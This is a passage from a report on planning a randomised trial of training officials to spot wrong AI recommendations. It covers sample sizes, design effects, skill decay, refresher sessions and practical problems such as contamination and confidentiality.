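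### How many people the trial needs

Suppose that untrained people follow 50% of the wrong recommendations and that the course is worth its cost if it lowers this to 30%. The organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size (80% power), and accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard formula:

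Decisions per group = 7.85 × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7] ÷ (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

The 7.85 comes from the chosen 80% power and 5% significance level. The square brackets contain the variation in yes-or-no decisions at the two rates, and the last part is the square of the difference between the rates.

Ninety decisions would need only nine or ten people with ten seeded errors each if every decision were independent. But someone who follows one wrong recommendation is more likely to follow the next, so ten decisions by one person give less information than ten decisions by ten people. The design effect corrects for this:

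Design effect = 1 + (decisions per person − 1) × within-person correlation

With ten decisions per person and a correlation of 0.2 between one person's decisions, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The trial then needs about 253 decisions, or 26 people, per group.

| Within-person correlation | Design effect | Decisions per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 171 | 18 |
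| 0.2 | 2.8 | 253 | 26 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 334 | 34 |
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 415 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 496 | 50 |

The 0.2 is an assumption. It means that if people follow half of the wrong recommendations on average, roughly two-thirds of them have personal rates between 28% and 72%. At 0.4 the range would be 18% to 82%, which is quite plausible for a mixture of sceptics and enthusiasts. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations between 0 and 0.20, but those are for students in the same class, not for repeated decisions by one person. The baseline test will give a first estimate, and the organisers can recruit more offices if that estimate is high.

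At a correlation of 0.2, doubling the seeded errors to 20 per person would reduce the required sample by only four people per group. Using the baseline scores in the analysis would reduce it more. If people's underlying tendency to follow wrong advice correlated at 0.8 between the two tests, the requirement would fall from 26 people per group to 18, according to Rutterford and colleagues' formula.

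These figures assume that the trial randomises individuals. Colleagues in the same office probably share habits, so randomising whole offices would give less information from the same number of people. If the correlation between two people in one office were 0.05, the design effect for offices of four would rise from 2.8 to 4.3, and each group would need ten offices. Rutterford and colleagues suggest adding one more office per group when numbers are small, and a second extra office would allow for one dropping out. That makes 12 offices, or 48 people, per group. One group would fill a course now, and the other would fill a later one.

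Even a trial of this size would leave some doubt about whether the training makes participants too suspicious of good advice. If both groups followed 80% of correct recommendations, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 percentage points, so the trial could rule out a large fall in the use of good advice but not a modest one.

A department with only 12 offices in total would have little better than an even chance of detecting the improvement. It could join with other departments and pool the results. If it had just one group to train, it could copy Kayani (2026), who gave half the judges on a two-day course a test before the training and the other half the same test afterwards. If people are assigned to the two halves at random, the difference between the halves' scores estimates the immediate effect of the course. But nobody remains untrained, so this design cannot show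 how much of the effect would last.

### How quickly the skills might fade

No study has followed officials' ability to judge AI advice for months after a course, so the best guide is research on other skills. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined 457 reports and estimated that people who don't use a skill lose half their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months. Their gains in speed last about twice as long. If the same is true of judging AI advice, officials might still work through a brief quickly after they have become worse at catching its errors.

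The estimate comes from skills that involve physical movement, and judgement may fade at a different rate. An older review, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), also found substantial losses when people did not practise. Officials who use the tool every week do get practice, but they may be practising skipping the checks, so using AI is not enough to maintain the skill. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people's unaided accuracy at judging true and false items declined over four weeks of sessions in which an AI helped them.

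Trattner cites more hopeful studies, in which simple rules for judging claims about medical treatments still helped people a year after they learned them in school lessons or from a podcast. This is a reason to teach officials a few rules rather than a long list of failures.

Fading also makes the follow-up harder to interpret. If a skill lost half its gain steadily over 6.5 months, about a quarter would be gone after three months, and a 20-point improvement would shrink to 15 points. With individual assignment, detecting a 15-point improvement would take 47 people per group, compared with 26 for 20 points. With 12 offices per group, the trial would have only about a 60% chance of detecting it, although using the baseline scores would raise that chance. So a non-significant result at three months would not prove that the course's effect had worn off.

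The organisers should hold the third test before any refresher, and give no answers until everyone has finished, so that the test measures what people remember rather than what they have just relearned. The refresher can be short. In the oil-rig experiment, individual scores fell from 141 to 86 during the break, but reached 162 within a two-hour session. An hour of new cases every three months, based on the current version of the tool, would be a reasonable starting point.

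### Practical problems

Senior people may not give up two days. In Pakistan, the judges trained in six 90-minute evening sessions over three weeks, and more than 95% of those enrolled submitted at least one assignment. But they could earn a certificate, and the best had a chance of a trip to Zurich, so a busy minister might be less diligent. The two-day programme could also be spread over six shorter sessions, which would probably help people remember more. If an official sends a deputy or leaves early, the organisers should still count the office in the group it was randomly assigned to. Otherwise the trained group would contain only the keenest offices.

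Participants will expect planted errors, especially after a course full of them, and may search a test far more carefully than they would a brief at work. Telling both groups that any number of recommendations may be wrong makes the comparison somewhat fairer, but the trained group will still be more alert. Surprising but true statements in the cases also help. The best check is an audit of real briefs from the three months after the course, to which the offices should consent at the start.

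Colleagues may also share answers, so everyone should take each test on the same day, with the cases in a different order for each person. The academy in the econometrics trial told recruits not to discuss the material, and the researchers working with the judges monitored JudgeGPT accounts for signs of shared passwords. Trained officials may still tell friends in the other group what they learned. That would make the course look less effective than it is, so a positive result would still be credible.

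Some departments cannot show outside researchers their tools or documents, but they can use a training copy of the tool with invented documents like those for the Marn dam. Officials may also fear a headline about a minister who failed an AI test. The organisers should give individual scores only to the person concerned, store them under code numbers and publish only group results. Mehmood and colleagues withheld even the year their recruits joined the service, because the academy had political concerns. The public registration can also withhold some details. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the registry entry for the seeded-error trial with doctors, put the number of flawed cases in a hidden field.

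Some institutions object to random assignment. The academy in Pakistan normally forbids it, and allowed it only because the pandemic had moved the training online. Random assignment is easier to accept if everyone is eventually trained. If a department has places for only 12 offices this season, a lottery is also fairer than allocating them by seniority.

The trial would mainly require people's time. Two courses would take about 190 working days of participants' time, and the tests outside the courses about 40 more. If an expert needed half a day to write and check each of the 84 test and practice cases, that would add 42 days. A department that already plans to train these offices would use the 190 days anyway, so the trial would add only the extra tests, the marking and some of the case-writing. Several departments could share the cases, provided they kept the test cases confidential and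 retired any that leaked.
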